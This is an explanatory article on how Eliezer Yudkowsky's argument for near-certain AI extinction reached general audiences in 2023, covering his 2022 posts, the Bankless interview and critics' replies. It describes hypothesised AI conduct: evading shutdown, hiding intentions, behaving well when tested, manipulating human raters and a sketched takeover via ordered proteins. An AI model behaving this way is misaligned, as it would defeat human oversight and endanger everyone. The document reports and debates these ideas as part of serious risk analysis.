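# How the case for near-certain AI doom reached the general public in 2023

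## What was the case for near-certain doom, and who knew of it before 2023?

In 2023 the American AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky told general audiences, on podcasts, in TIME magazine and on the TED stage, that building superhuman AI under present conditions would almost certainly kill everyone. He had warned of the danger for two decades and had set out the bleakest version of his argument at length in 2022, but mostly for people who followed a few internet forums. His 2023 appearances drew rebuttals from other researchers, a question at a White House press briefing, and complaints from people who shared much of his worry but disliked how he expressed it.

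Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI that can handle roughly the range of thinking tasks that people can. A superintelligence outperforms all of humanity at every such task. Alignment is the problem of making an AI's goals and behaviour match its makers' intentions and be acceptable to humans. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A person's p(doom) is the probability they give to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term dates back to at least a 2009 forum comment and spread widely in 2023. People's figures are seldom strictly comparable, because some count only extinction, some assume that AGI gets built and others don't, and many give no time frame.

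### Yudkowsky and MIRI

Yudkowsky, born in 1979, left school before high school and taught himself. In 2000 he co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California. By his own account, he has worked since 2001 on how to keep a powerful AI from killing everyone. In 2009 he launched LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI that became the main meeting place for people who took the problem seriously. Many others know him only for a long Harry Potter fan novel. Much of MIRI's work was theoretical research into what a trustworthy artificial agent would look like. In December 2020 Nate Soares, who led the institute, reported that the research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed.

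### Two posts from 2022

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a LessWrong post announcing "Death with Dignity" as MIRI's new strategy. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the post opened by saying it was obvious that humanity would not solve alignment "or even try very hard". It also declared survival unattainable. Yudkowsky suggested that people who agreed should stop pinning their hopes on survival and work for "dignity", which he defined as humanity's log odds of surviving. For a survival probability *p*, this is log₂(*p* / (1 − *p*)), measured in bits. Raising the chance of survival from one in a thousand to about one in five hundred adds one bit, as does moving from even odds to two to one in favor. On this scale, people have a reason to keep working even when the absolute probability barely changes.

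The post's date and its closing exchange about whether it was an April Fool's joke left readers unsure how seriously to take it. A MIRI colleague explained in the comments, with Yudkowsky's endorsement, that the title and the closing answer were jokes, but that the pessimism was sincere and MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk.

He also explained in the post why he was speaking openly. He wrote that he had followed the rule of not panicking people for some time, that it hadn't particularly worked, and that there were no plans left for a public panic to disrupt. He still advised readers not to run through the streets wailing of doom, saying this would associate a true belief with people who can't control their emotions. Some of his allies later judged his own public manner by a similar standard.

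Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) followed in June. It has 43 numbered points, which he introduces as a poorly organised list of individual rants. He wrote it for insiders and takes two ideas as settled. Orthogonality is the claim that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different goals give a system reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. He tells readers who don't know these ideas, or don't see why they are true, to find a different introduction. The main argument can be reduced to five premises, though the list doesn't present it as a single derivation.

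1. AI can go far beyond human ability, and a system far enough beyond it could defeat humanity. Yudkowsky points to AlphaZero, a game-playing program that passed all accumulated human knowledge of Go after a day or so of playing against itself. To show that killing everyone is physically possible he sketches a scenario: the system emails DNA sequences to a firm that makes proteins to order, bribes or persuades someone to mix the results, and obtains microscopic machines that spread through the air and strike everyone at once. He offers this as a lower bound, on the view that a smarter planner would find something better.

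2. Nobody knows how to instil a chosen goal in such a system. Training adjusts a network until its outputs score well, and many different inner goals could produce the same good scores. Natural selection optimised humans for one thing, passing on their genes, and humans went on to invent contraception. Scores that come from human raters have a further flaw, since fooling the raters also earns them. Nor can developers check what they have made by looking inside, because they cannot yet read a plan or a goal off the billions of numbers that make up a modern AI.

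3. A capable system with some other goal has reason to disempower people. Malice doesn't come into it. Humans might switch the system off or build a rival, and either would get in the way of nearly any goal. MIRI had looked for a formula for an agent that would let itself be shut down without actively trying to bring the shutdown about, and had not found one.

4. The first serious failure allows no second try. Developers can experiment freely on weak systems. Sooner or later, though, someone runs a system able to kill everyone, and the safety methods worked out on the weak ones have to hold there the first time. Yudkowsky expects some problems to appear only at that level, among them a system that behaves well because it has worked out that it is being tested.

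5. The work has a deadline. Computing hardware is everywhere and better algorithms keep getting published. Two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, on his estimate, five others will be able to as well. A careful laboratory that holds back buys a little time, and one that builds something weak and safe does nothing to stop the next.

Yudkowsky attributes nearly all the lethality to the fourth premise. He thinks researchers could build an aligned superintelligence if they had a hundred years and unlimited retries, and could probably do it in six months with a textbook from a century in the future. His prediction is therefore about present methods and the present schedule, and he says he is not claiming that alignment is impossible. The fifth premise has political consequences. He writes that if the major developers all abstained, this would only postpone the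 deadline, unless progress in hardware and software stopped completely across the whole Earth. In TIME the following March, he demanded something close to such a halt.

The support for these premises is uneven. AlphaZero shows that a machine can surpass human knowledge in a board game with fixed rules, which is far from showing that one can do so in science or war. The second premise relies heavily on human evolution, which *AGI Ruin* itself describes as the one data point we have of an optimising process producing general intelligence. A single case can justify serious worry, but it is weak evidence for near-certainty, and much of the later argument with critics was about whether training a neural network resembles natural selection closely enough for the comparison to hold.

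### How near-certainty differs from a serious risk

*AGI Ruin* assigns no probabilities to its separate premises. It says that present techniques will kill everyone with "probability roughly 1". Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. He would accept an AGI that did some world-saving task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He adds that a team able to get the risk below near-certainty could probably get it under 5 percent with only slightly more effort. On this view, there are few intermediate levels of risk, so someone who says 30 percent is mostly expressing doubt about whether the argument is right.

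Yudkowsky's p(doom) is usually listed as above 95 percent. In *DoomsdAI*, a newspaper profile in DT Next, the reporter recalls Yudkowsky saying at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 percent chance AI would kill the reporter. Lawfare, discussing his 2025 book with Soares, found his pessimism unchanged since 2022.

Most of the other prominent people who warned of extinction gave much lower numbers. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the founders of modern machine learning, put the chance of catastrophe at about 20 percent in July 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award with him, said in 2024 that his own impression was above 50 percent, but that he lowered it to 10 to 20 percent to account for the views of others. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, wrote in April 2023 that there was roughly a 50 percent chance that humanity would irreversibly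 mess up its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, within a hundred years. The median answer was 5 percent, and a minority of high estimates raised the mean to 14.4 percent. At the low end, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has said less than 0.01 percent.

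Even researchers at MIRI disagreed about how likely doom was. In a survey from about 2021, five of them put the chance of an existentially bad outcome from AI at 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent. Three of the five thus gave humanity roughly a one-in-three chance of avoiding such an outcome.

The size of the risk estimate matters mainly for policy. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent can coherently want AI development to continue, with more safety research, testing and regulation to reduce the risk. Someone who puts it at 99 percent expects continued development to end in catastrophe and thinks these measures would barely help. Both will say in public that AI could cause human extinction, so a casual listener may not notice that they want different policies.

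### The audience before 2023, and why it grew

The 2022 posts had few but engaged readers. "Death with Dignity" collected more than 500 comments. Two weeks after *AGI Ruin*, and partly in response to it, Christiano published a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. In August, members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, posted their opinions of the arguments. Many of these people belonged to effective altruism or had ties to it. The movement tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much of alignment research. Yudkowsky wrote in *AGI Ruin* that he had been working on the problem for 21 years, that others in effective altruism had noticed it seven years before, and that outsiders had begun to notice only in the last two.

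The milder idea that AI might end humanity was more widely known. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought related arguments, with credit to Yudkowsky, to a wide readership in 2014, and the standard university textbook on AI discussed Yudkowsky's proposals. Also in 2014, the Financial Times reported that Soares saw only a 5 percent chance that anyone would program sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. But the claim that AI would almost certainly end humanity, and fairly soon, had hardly spread beyond the forums.

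OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months analysts at UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users. In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, made headlines by threatening some users and declaring its love to one of them. On 14 March OpenAI released GPT-4, which scored around the top tenth of candidates on a simulated bar exam in OpenAI's own tests. The case for doom began with machines outthinking people, and until then lay listeners had to imagine such machines. After these releases they could talk to an AI at home and see it improve within months. GPT-4's exam score had no bearing on another premise of the case, that it is hard to instil the intended goals in a machine. Sydney's behaviour was more relevant to that premise, since Microsoft clearly had not wanted a chatbot that threatened its customers.

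Many others were also raising alarms that spring, so Yudkowsky's own effect on the public is hard to isolate. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published the pause letter, a call for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Hinton left Google at the start of May and began to speak about the dangers. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety issued the extinction statement, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. More than a hundred professors of AI signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

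Yudkowsky's main appearances in 2023 ranged from a six-minute talk to a four-hour interview. Their audiences are hard to measure because online view counts have kept rising since then and exclude everyone who listened through a podcast app.

| Date (2023) | Appearance | Format and approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast | Interview, over an hour and a half |
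| 29 March | TIME magazine | Opinion article |
| 30 March | Lex Fridman Podcast | Interview, over three hours |
| 6 April | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | Interview, four hours |
| April (official video in July) | TED conference, Vancouver | Talk in a six-minute slot |
| 8 May | EconTalk, an economics podcast | Interview, over an hour |
| 15 August | Debate with the programmer George Hotz | Live online debate, about an hour and a half |

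## What did listeners hear in the Bankless interview of February 2023?

Bankless is a podcast about cryptocurrency, hosted by Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman, and many of its listeners invest in it. On 20 February 2023 they released a 98-minute interview with Yudkowsky, *We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023). The hosts say in the episode notes that they wanted to do an episode on AI. It was their first on the subject, according to the sales page for Bankless' *We're All Gonna Die*, a digital collectible made from the episode, with 10 percent of the proceeds going to MIRI.

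ChatGPT had made AI topical, and Adams already knew Yudkowsky's work from reading many of his essays and hearing him on Sam Harris's podcast in 2018. MIRI also had supporters in the crypto world, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, who had given it money.

The hosts had planned to start with ChatGPT and end with crypto and virtual worlds. One planned question was whether AIs might one day turn programmable money against the people who built it. Hoffman assumed that his audience already expected powerful AI within their lifetimes, but neither host was ready for Yudkowsky's view that it would almost certainly lead to doom.

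### ChatGPT and what might come after it

Adams first asked how worried people should be about ChatGPT. Yudkowsky answered that they shouldn't worry at all, because it wasn't smart enough to do anything really wrong, or really right either. Users kept discovering prompts that got better work out of it, but each discovery brought only a small improvement, and taking over the world would require a very large one. OpenAI had also trained the model mainly to predict what a person would write next. Yudkowsky reasoned that when it predicted badly, it probably lacked the ability to do better, since it would otherwise have used that ability.

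He hoped the technology would stall there. Language models might remain good enough for jobs where being right 80 percent of the time is acceptable but never become reliable enough to drive a car, and a ten-year lull in AI might follow. He didn't predict this, because investors were putting in so much money that even if they wasted nearly all of it, 1 percent of 10 billion dollars could still accomplish something. He doubted that the dangerous system would be a language model, but allowed that something like a "GPT-7" might be enough.

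So Yudkowsky was warning about a machine nobody had built. Listeners who tried ChatGPT and found it friendly and clumsy gained no evidence for or against his claim. They had to judge it by his arguments, which were mostly analogies.

He began by explaining what makes intelligence general. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human can look at a hive and imagine a honeycomb-shaped dam. Humans are more general than chimpanzees, he said, but not fully general, or they would be as good at writing software as at throwing things. The comparison allows for minds more general than ours, but it doesn't show how far they could surpass us or how hard they would be to build.

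### The stock price and the chess engine

Yudkowsky explained superintelligence to an audience of investors through the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect the available information. He thought the hypothesis was nearly always true relative to any one person, though not strictly true. Even an arrogant investor with a realistic sense of their record will claim to know better than the market about perhaps one price in a million. Someone who could beat the market on a tenth of all prices could double their money every day, and nobody does. If your uncle has a long story about why Microsoft stock must rise, you assume he is wrong, because professional traders would already have acted on it.

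A superintelligence would have that relation to all of humanity, on every subject. Its estimates might be wrong, but people couldn't tell in which direction.

This means the argument needs only a machine whose errors we can't find, although it is often misread as needing one that knows everything. Still, a market price comes from thousands of people with money at stake, who correct each other all day. It shows that many people together outdo one person, whereas Yudkowsky's argument needed a machine that outdoes many people together. He also mentioned an exception early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when the market misjudged events for a while and some of his friends made money from it. A market can be least trustworthy when something unprecedented happens, and an AI planning to defeat humanity would also have no earlier attempts to learn from.

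Prices don't act, so Yudkowsky used Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, as an example of a system that does. Stockfish's move may not be the best possible, but you can't find a better one without consulting another program, and if you substitute your own, you will do worse. A system with the same advantage in every domain would make plans that people couldn't improve on, given its goals. Yudkowsky acknowledged that this is a large step from chess, because Stockfish plays on a very narrow board and being better than you at chess doesn't make it better than you at everything.

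Yudkowsky turned to chess again when Hoffman suggested that nobody could know what would happen after superintelligence arrived. He said he couldn't predict the next move of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, because anyone who could predict every Kasparov move would play at least as well as Kasparov. But he could predict that the chess program Stockfish would beat Kasparov. In the same way, he couldn't predict a superintelligence's steps but could predict that people would not survive them. If everyone were still alive at the end, he argued, the machine would prefer some other arrangement of the atoms in their bodies and farms. He compared being told that people would survive to being told that Stockfish had blundered into a lost position.

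The Stockfish analogy is probably the most useful idea in the interview, because it answers listeners who think the lack of a detailed plan refutes the claim that a machine would kill everyone. We can be sure that the chess engine will beat us without knowing which moves it will play. But we are sure of this because we know its programmers built it to win, whereas the goal of a superintelligence is in dispute. If its goal were to keep people alive, the same reasoning would predict with equal confidence that they would live. The analogy therefore doesn't support the claim that a superintelligence would have a hostile goal, which needs a separate argument.

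Chess players also start with equal forces and can see the whole board. If the weaker player has enough extra pieces, skill no longer decides the game. A new AI would start without factories or an army, and the analogy doesn't show how large a handicap that is. When a listener later raised this objection, Yudkowsky replied that the machine would invent the technology it lacked, as humans once had, and would hire people for the first steps.

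### An AI that builds AI

Yudkowsky said the catastrophe would start with an advance in a research lab. An investor might pay for ten times as much computing hardware, or somebody might find a better algorithm or get last year's algorithm to work properly. The resulting system would pass some threshold, most obviously the ability to write the next AI. A system better than people at every task would also be better at building AI, so each version could build a stronger one, and its advantage would grow faster and faster. He said the system would then hide its intentions, use unwitting helpers to obtain physical technology of its own, and kill everyone at once.

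Hoffman recapped this by speaking of AIs that might enslave people. Yudkowsky corrected him, and Adams added that Yudkowsky had been very clear that the AIs would kill everybody.

Later Adams asked why there would be no warning, as there is with a slowly heating climate. Yudkowsky gave the example of Go, where programs reached professional level and one was beating the world champion a year later. Within another year, DeepMind had a system that started without any human games and surpassed everyone after training itself for about three days. He recalled a joke that one could name the half hour when it had played at human level, and the floor of the DeepMind building where this happened. He also made a falsifiable prediction. He expected superintelligence to kill everyone before weaker AI systems had killed a million people.

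The Go record shows that AI need not stop improving at human level. It is weaker evidence for a runaway process. Yudkowsky said that DeepMind's researchers had made the improvements between versions, and he took this to mean that self-improving systems would go faster still. But a Go program can learn by playing millions of games against itself. Designing better AI or new materials may require experiments, chips and electricity, which don't arrive faster because the designer thinks faster. Yudkowsky's conclusion that people would get no usable warning depends on how much those limits would slow self-improvement, which the interview didn't cover.

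### Why it wouldn't care about people

Adams asked why an AI would hate us. Yudkowsky said it wouldn't, but it would care about something else, and "you are made of atoms that it can use for something else." Adams asked whether it could be like a gentle parent, or ignore us as we mostly ignore ants. Yudkowsky asked him to picture every possible mind as a point in an enormous sphere, with all of humanity in one tiny corner. He said the sphere contains minds kinder than any human, but nobody knew how to pick one out.

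The picture separates two claims that are easy to confuse: that a good AI is impossible, and that we can't yet make one. Yudkowsky held only the second. The picture can also mislead, because a small corner of a large space seems unlikely to be reached. That would follow from its size only if developers picked a mind at random, but they train AI on human writing and select for behaviour they like. These methods may still get them nowhere near the right corner, but we can't tell that from the size of the space.

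Adams assumed that the hard part was teaching a machine morality, but Yudkowsky didn't believe anyone could safely use a powerful AI even for a task with no moral subtleties. His example was asking an AI to copy a strawberry, identical down to the cells, without destroying the world. The task requires a powerful system because no existing technology can do it. The example shows listeners where he thought the difficulty lay, but as an argument it mostly restates his claim in a more memorable form.

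He supported this claim with a comparison to human evolution, which he had already used in *AGI Ruin*, and on the podcast he added the example of ice cream. Our ancestors evolved to want honey, salt and fatty meat, which kept them alive. Ice cream has more sugar and fat together than anything in their world, and it satisfies those cravings better than the foods that shaped them. A system trained to predict people might similarly come to prefer something that resembles people and is easier to predict. He offered this as a wild guess, though an informed one.

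The ice cream example shows how training can appear to succeed and then, in new surroundings, fail in a way nobody asked for. Yudkowsky drew the careful conclusion that no law of nature or mathematics guarantees that optimising for one thing produces a mind that wants that thing. That is surely right, and it is a good reason not to assume success. Near-certain failure is a much stronger claim, which he reached by asking why AI should be any different from us. He also conceded that gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment by which developers train neural networks, differs from natural selection. Evolution has to pass everything through a small genome, which favours simple solutions, and he thought that gradient descent, without that limit, would probably do worse. Someone could as easily think that a process able to convey more detail would do better. Quintin Pope, a machine-learning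 researcher, later examined the episode's claims in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*.

### No second attempt

Adams asked whether this was the consensus and, if not, why other clever people weren't alarmed. Yudkowsky said that it wasn't the consensus and that most of the eminent scientists who mocked the view had never engaged with it. Others knew the arguments and still disagreed, and he accused them of the optimism that new fields usually begin with. His example was the founders of AI, who proposed in 1955 that ten researchers could make substantial progress on language and self-improving machines in two months. Yudkowsky, who had met two of them, said that they weren't idiots but that the work had taken about seventy years.

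Yudkowsky thought alignment could go the same way if people could survive their mistakes. He thought researchers would solve it with fifty years and unlimited retries; in *AGI Ruin* he had allowed them a hundred years. But he expected that the first team of optimists to build a powerful enough AI would destroy the world, leaving nobody to learn from the mistake.

The early history of AI is good evidence that talented people underestimate new problems. But AI researchers also learned from seventy years of harmless failures, and alignment researchers can do the same with systems too weak to kill anyone. Yudkowsky thought that such lessons would mostly not carry over to stronger systems. In the follow-up session he said that stopping a chatbot from threatening its users was a different problem from aligning those systems and "just kind of looks related". A moment later he granted that the two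 were similar at their core, since both meant getting a system to do what you want and nothing else. If they are similar, practice on weak systems should help to some degree. How much it helps may be the main disagreement between him and milder pessimists, and the interview did not pursue the question.

Adams asked what a good outcome would look like. "It looks like me being wrong," Yudkowsky said. He was sure that he was wrong about something, but this didn't comfort him. Someone building the first rocket will also be wrong about something, he argued, but the mistake is unlikely to send the rocket twice as high on half the fuel. This is a good answer to listeners who thought uncertainty must soften a forecast, provided that alignment is like rocketry, with one narrow way to succeed and many ways to fail. Someone who expects training to give developers roughly what they ask for would reject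 the comparison.

He explained the politics of AI with an analogy about nuclear weapons made from laundry detergent. Before the first nuclear test, physicists worried that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, calculated that this was extremely unlikely, and went ahead. In his analogy, anyone could make nuclear weapons out of detergent, and the piles produced more gold as they grew, but a pile above some size that nobody could calculate would ignite the atmosphere. Companies would keep adding detergent. The analogy assumes without argument that such a size exists. It illustrates how people could each act on ordinary incentives and reach a result none of them wanted, and why governments find it hard to ban something when they can't say where the danger starts.

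Hoffman thought Yudkowsky meant that using ChatGPT too much might set off the explosion. Yudkowsky said that people could run ChatGPT any number of times without causing it, and that the danger came from laboratories building larger systems. Adams proposed making good AIs to fight the bad ones. Yudkowsky replied that nobody knew how to make a good one.

Yudkowsky didn't expect governments to help. As an example of how remote an adequate agreement was, he asked how the world could ever reach a treaty under which the United States and China would use nuclear weapons against Russia if it built too large a cluster of AI chips. He said any hope lay in a technical solution, and anyone counting on a political one hadn't understood the technical problem. Just over five weeks later, he called for an international halt to large AI training runs in an article for TIME.

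### How the hosts took it

Partway through, Adams told Yudkowsky that he and Hoffman had planned to finish on crypto and the metaverse, but that this now felt pointless. Hoffman compared the situation to *Don't Look Up*, a film in which people ignore a comet heading for Earth. By the end, Adams said he felt like the film's news anchor, who has no idea how to respond to the scientist beside him. Adams then read out the show's usual legal notice, which warns that crypto is risky and that you could lose everything, and Hoffman remarked that crypto was apparently less risky than AI.

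The hosts recorded an introduction after the interview. In it, Adams told listeners not to play the episode unless they were ready for an existential crisis, and said he was "kind of serious about this". The interview had shaken him, and he wanted to refute his guest but didn't know enough to do so. He said he appreciated the honesty in the way a patient might appreciate a doctor who tells them their illness is terminal. Hoffman was calmer, and said his disposition was to shrug and go on with his life. In the follow-up, he passed on a listener's theory that Adams had taken it harder because he had children.

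Adams had used the medical comparison in the interview too, when he asked how long humanity had. Yudkowsky said he had no idea. He said it could be three years or fifteen, but he couldn't see it taking fifty unless a giant catastrophe hit civilisation first. He noted that the Wright brothers had put powered flight fifty years away shortly before they flew.

The comparison to a terminal diagnosis fits how the hosts felt, but it gave Yudkowsky an authority that nobody has on this subject. A doctor who calls a cancer terminal has seen what happened to thousands of earlier patients, whereas Yudkowsky had only an argument, which the hosts said they couldn't check. Adams also admitted that they had been unprepared and had sometimes asked several questions at once, so listeners heard opposing views mostly as Yudkowsky described them. When Adams asked for a second opinion, Yudkowsky named Paul Christiano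 as the person who disagreed with him and held a coherent technical view. He also suggested the economist Robin Hanson, an old debating opponent, who later replied to the episode.

The hosts normally follow each interview with a conversation for paying members. They released the one after this interview for free the next day because, according to the description of Bankless' *DEBRIEF* (2023), the fate of humanity might depend on it.

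### The follow-up session

Yudkowsky had offered to come back if there was interest, and shortly after the release he took listeners' questions in a live audio session on Twitter. One listener asked why an AI wouldn't just leave Earth and let us be. He said it could if it wanted to, but using up the planet's accessible energy before leaving would give it a slightly earlier start on the rest of the universe. He agreed that it would need to care about people only a tiny bit to spare them. But he said that making it care a little was as hard as making it care completely, just as a computer that runs Windows 11 a small fraction of the time still needs somebody to write all of Windows 11. This argument assumes that concern for people is a single piece of engineering that a system either has in full or lacks. If training instead leaves a system with a jumble of partial motives, like the one he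 thought humans ended up with, a weak concern for people might be among them.

Hoffman passed on the more hopeful idea that AI might absorb human values because developers train it on human writing, which is full of them. Yudkowsky saw "a distant glimmer of hope" in this, since a system that predicts people well must have learned something about what they value. But he said that this knowledge wouldn't guide the system's own choices, and that nobody knew how to find the relevant part and make it do so, because morality isn't a separate, labelled part of how people think.

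Adams reported that some people were dismissing the episode as "Doomerism", since every generation thinks it is the last. Yudkowsky replied by mocking the idea of estimating the danger from past predictions. He used a rule of Laplace's, by which something that has happened *s* times in *n* trials has an estimated chance of (*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2) of happening in the next. If you know only that people once expected nuclear weapons to destroy the world, and that the weapons didn't, then *s* is 0, *n* is 1, and the estimated chance that AI will do so is one in three. Counting more failed prophecies makes the estimate as low as you like. He argued that you have to study how something works to learn whether it is dangerous, and that psychoanalysing the people who warn about it won't tell you. This is a fair answer to the charge, but it also means that the sincerity Adams found so affecting is not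 evidence of danger.

Then Adams asked why we couldn't have a very capable AI tell us how to solve alignment. Yudkowsky said that a superintelligence would know the answer but would tell us only if it wanted to, and that if we could build one that wanted to, we would already have solved alignment.

Adams had also allowed for an AI a little short of superintelligence, and Yudkowsky gave two further reasons not to rely on one to solve alignment. First, he thought alignment was about the worst job to give a machine you didn't trust, because it draws on AI, computers, human psychology and the behaviour of clever adversaries. If such a machine could do useful work, he thought it would be better to ask for something narrower that would stop the next developer from destroying the world, such as nanotechnology, which involves only physics and chemistry. Second, people would struggle to check its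 work on alignment. He pointed out that his listeners could hardly tell whether he was telling the truth about alignment, while a claim about the strength of sapphire would be easier to test.

The circularity is a decisive reason not to trust an unaligned superintelligence. The case against trusting weaker helpers depends on how hard their work is to check, which surely varies. Researchers can rerun an experiment or verify a proof without trusting whoever suggested it. Yudkowsky plainly believed that the important parts of alignment can't be broken into pieces that can be checked this way, but he gave no reason to think this is true of all of it.

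Adams also read Yudkowsky a line that he attributed to an executive director at MIRI: "We've given up hope, but not the fight." Yudkowsky replied, "What else is there to do?" If you have no good ideas, he said, you take your mediocre ones and pursue them until the world ends. He wasn't claiming that survival was impossible. In the first interview he had said that he would keep fighting to the end and wouldn't do so with literally no hope, since he might be wrong in a way that made the problem easier. The line repeats the idea of "dignity" from his 2022 post, that small gains in the odds are worth working for even when the odds stay terrible. A listener who didn't know the post could easily have heard it as plain despair. When Hoffman asked about human ingenuity, Yudkowsky compared that hope to a stage four cancer patient's hope that their body will suddenly rally, which it usually doesn't.

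### Why he agreed to appear

Yudkowsky said he had time for podcasts because he was on sabbatical. He felt burned out after twenty years on the problem, and his health wasn't good. He also thought AI had become visibly powerful enough that he could say what he had believed for some time and be understood.

Yudkowsky told the hosts that he might as well go on the podcast "as an experiment", say what he thought and see what happened. He thought the interview would probably do more harm than good, by sending him a crowd of people with clever ideas that he had been arguing against since about 2003. At best, he thought, somebody with the right level of pessimism would hear it and think of something he hadn't. Asked what listeners should take away, he said only that they shouldn't make things worse.

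The interview drew a large audience compared with Yudkowsky's earlier posts. An undated copy of its YouTube page shows 294,537 views (Bankless, 2023).

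## Which objections did interviewers and critics raise, and how were they answered?

The Bankless hosts had wanted to refute Yudkowsky but hadn't known how. Over the next two months, better-prepared people tried. Pope, who put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, went through the episode claim by claim in March. At the end of that month, Lex Fridman, whose podcast has a very large audience, talked with Yudkowsky for over three hours. Dwarkesh Patel, another podcaster, recorded a four-hour conversation with Yudkowsky the day after the TIME article appeared and spent most of it arguing with him. On 17 April, the Bankless hosts released *Eliezer is Wrong. We’re NOT Going to Die with Robin Hanson* (2023), an interview with the economist Yudkowsky had suggested to them.

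These critics doubted that ordinary training would produce a hostile superintelligence and that anyone could be nearly certain of the outcome. They mostly did not dispute that such a system could defeat humanity.

### Is evolution a fair model of AI training?

Yudkowsky cited human evolution as his main evidence that training can miss its target. Patel questioned whether evolution had missed by much. He said that most people still want children and care for their relatives, and that there are billions of people.

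Yudkowsky answered with a hypothetical in which parents could have healthier, brighter and more cheerful children by replacing all of the children's DNA with a sturdier material that carried entirely different information. He expected many parents to accept once their friends were doing it, and then the genes would be gone. He said people had kept their DNA so far because nobody had offered them anything better. Patel said he would take the offer himself but doubted that most people would. He asked why they shouldn't go by the evidence they had, which was that people were still having children in a world very unlike the ancestral one. Yudkowsky replied that the same reasoning would imply that 2024 would never arrive, since it never had before.

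Yudkowsky is right that behaviour under few options is a poor guide to behaviour under many. But this reply weakens his own example. Evolution is useful to his argument because it actually happened, but so far it has produced only a partial drift, since people use contraception and yet number eight billion. The complete break, in which people discard their genes, has not happened yet and is another forecast.

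Pope objected to the comparison itself. He divided learning in humans and in AI systems into three levels.

| What the level does | In humans | In AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Sets up the learning process | Genome | Training code |
| Stores what the learner has learned | Connections between brain cells | Weights, the numbers that training adjusts |
| Applies it to the present situation | Activity of brain cells | Activations, the numbers computed for each input |

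Evolution works on the genome and has very little direct influence on what a person learns during life, and children don't inherit their parents' beliefs or skills. AI training directly adjusts a model's knowledge and habits. Evolution also couldn't have made our ancestors care about genetic fitness itself, because they had no concept of it, whereas a model trained on human writing will have some concept of human values. Pope compared evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport while controlling only the shape of its body at takeoff.

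Pope argued that ancestral and modern people are two separate training runs with the same code, so the taste for ice cream isn't a case of a trained system misbehaving in new surroundings. Modern people learn to want more ice cream because eating it sets off their reward circuits. He concluded that developers should not reward an AI for bad actions, but added that this isn't easy, since they often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

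Pope's distinction removes most of evolution's value as a guide to how badly AI training is likely to go. A smaller worry remains, because his remedy works only if developers can recognise bad actions. Yudkowsky had raised this worry with Patel without relying on evolution, asking whether there was really nothing to gain by manipulating the human raters who decide what gets rewarded.

Yudkowsky first replied to Pope that the piece was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. He also thought it odd to pick apart an unscripted podcast meant for lay people, and suggested that Pope choose an item from *AGI Ruin*. Pope replied that he had addressed the item about evolution seven months earlier, and that hardly anyone had commented.

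A reader objected to Yudkowsky's ice cream analogy by pointing out that our ancestors could have poured honey over animal fat. An equal mixture of the two is about 41 percent sugar and 50 percent fat, compared with roughly 20 and 10 percent for ice cream. Yudkowsky conceded the point but thought a harder-to-explain version of the analogy still held. In this version, people came to prefer a food whose appeal depends on odd details, such as being frozen, that almost nobody could have predicted from their past. This is a better argument for unpredictability than the version he told on Bankless, but it still doesn't answer Pope's objection about the levels.

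### Would a system trained on human text share human values?

Patel thought language models offered a reason for hope that evolution didn't. He argued that a model has to simulate the thoughts and feelings behind human writing to produce it, so its developers start from something like human psychology. Yudkowsky replied that an actress who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer doesn't turn into Buffy. Patel compared the model instead to a child who is told to be nice, and said the child is more likely to become nice than to keep up an act for twenty years.

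Yudkowsky thought this depended on how foreign the role was. His parents had tried to raise him as an Orthodox Jew, and he had learned to comply and pretend. Patel observed that most children keep the religion they grow up in. Yudkowsky replied that they do so because the surviving religions are the ones that suit people, and that many more children would leave a religion brought by aliens.

Patel then argued that training tends to favour simple solutions, and that a system that is nice is simpler than one that only pretends to be. Yudkowsky replied that developers weren't training the model to be any one person. It has to continue text by anyone on the internet and switch characters as soon as it identifies the speaker. Predicting every player in a chess database is a very different skill from being an average player, and he thought predicting all of humanity was just as different from being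 human.

Fridman asked whether there was something deeply human in the text AI learns from. Yudkowsky called the text a shadow of humanity, from which an alien could learn what people are like inside without becoming human. He also asked Fridman to imagine himself in a box, thinking much faster than the aliens who had built it. One listener objected that this scenario assumes the point in dispute, since a machine that learns almost everything it knows from people is perhaps more like a fast human mind in a world of slow humans.

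Pope disputed the image of human minds as a tiny part of an enormous sphere. A network with 30 million adjustable numbers is a point in a space of 30 million dimensions, but he argued that realistic training reaches only a tiny fraction of that space. In one experiment he cited, researchers trained an image-recognition network of nearly that size while varying only 40 numbers. In another, researchers joined parts of separately trained networks, and the combined network still worked. Pope concluded that systems trained in similar ways on similar data turn out alike. Since most of the data is human writing, he expected them to be more like us than the image implies.

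Developers therefore don't draw a mind at random. But a small region of possible minds isn't necessarily a safe one, and two systems can represent the world in the same way and have different goals.

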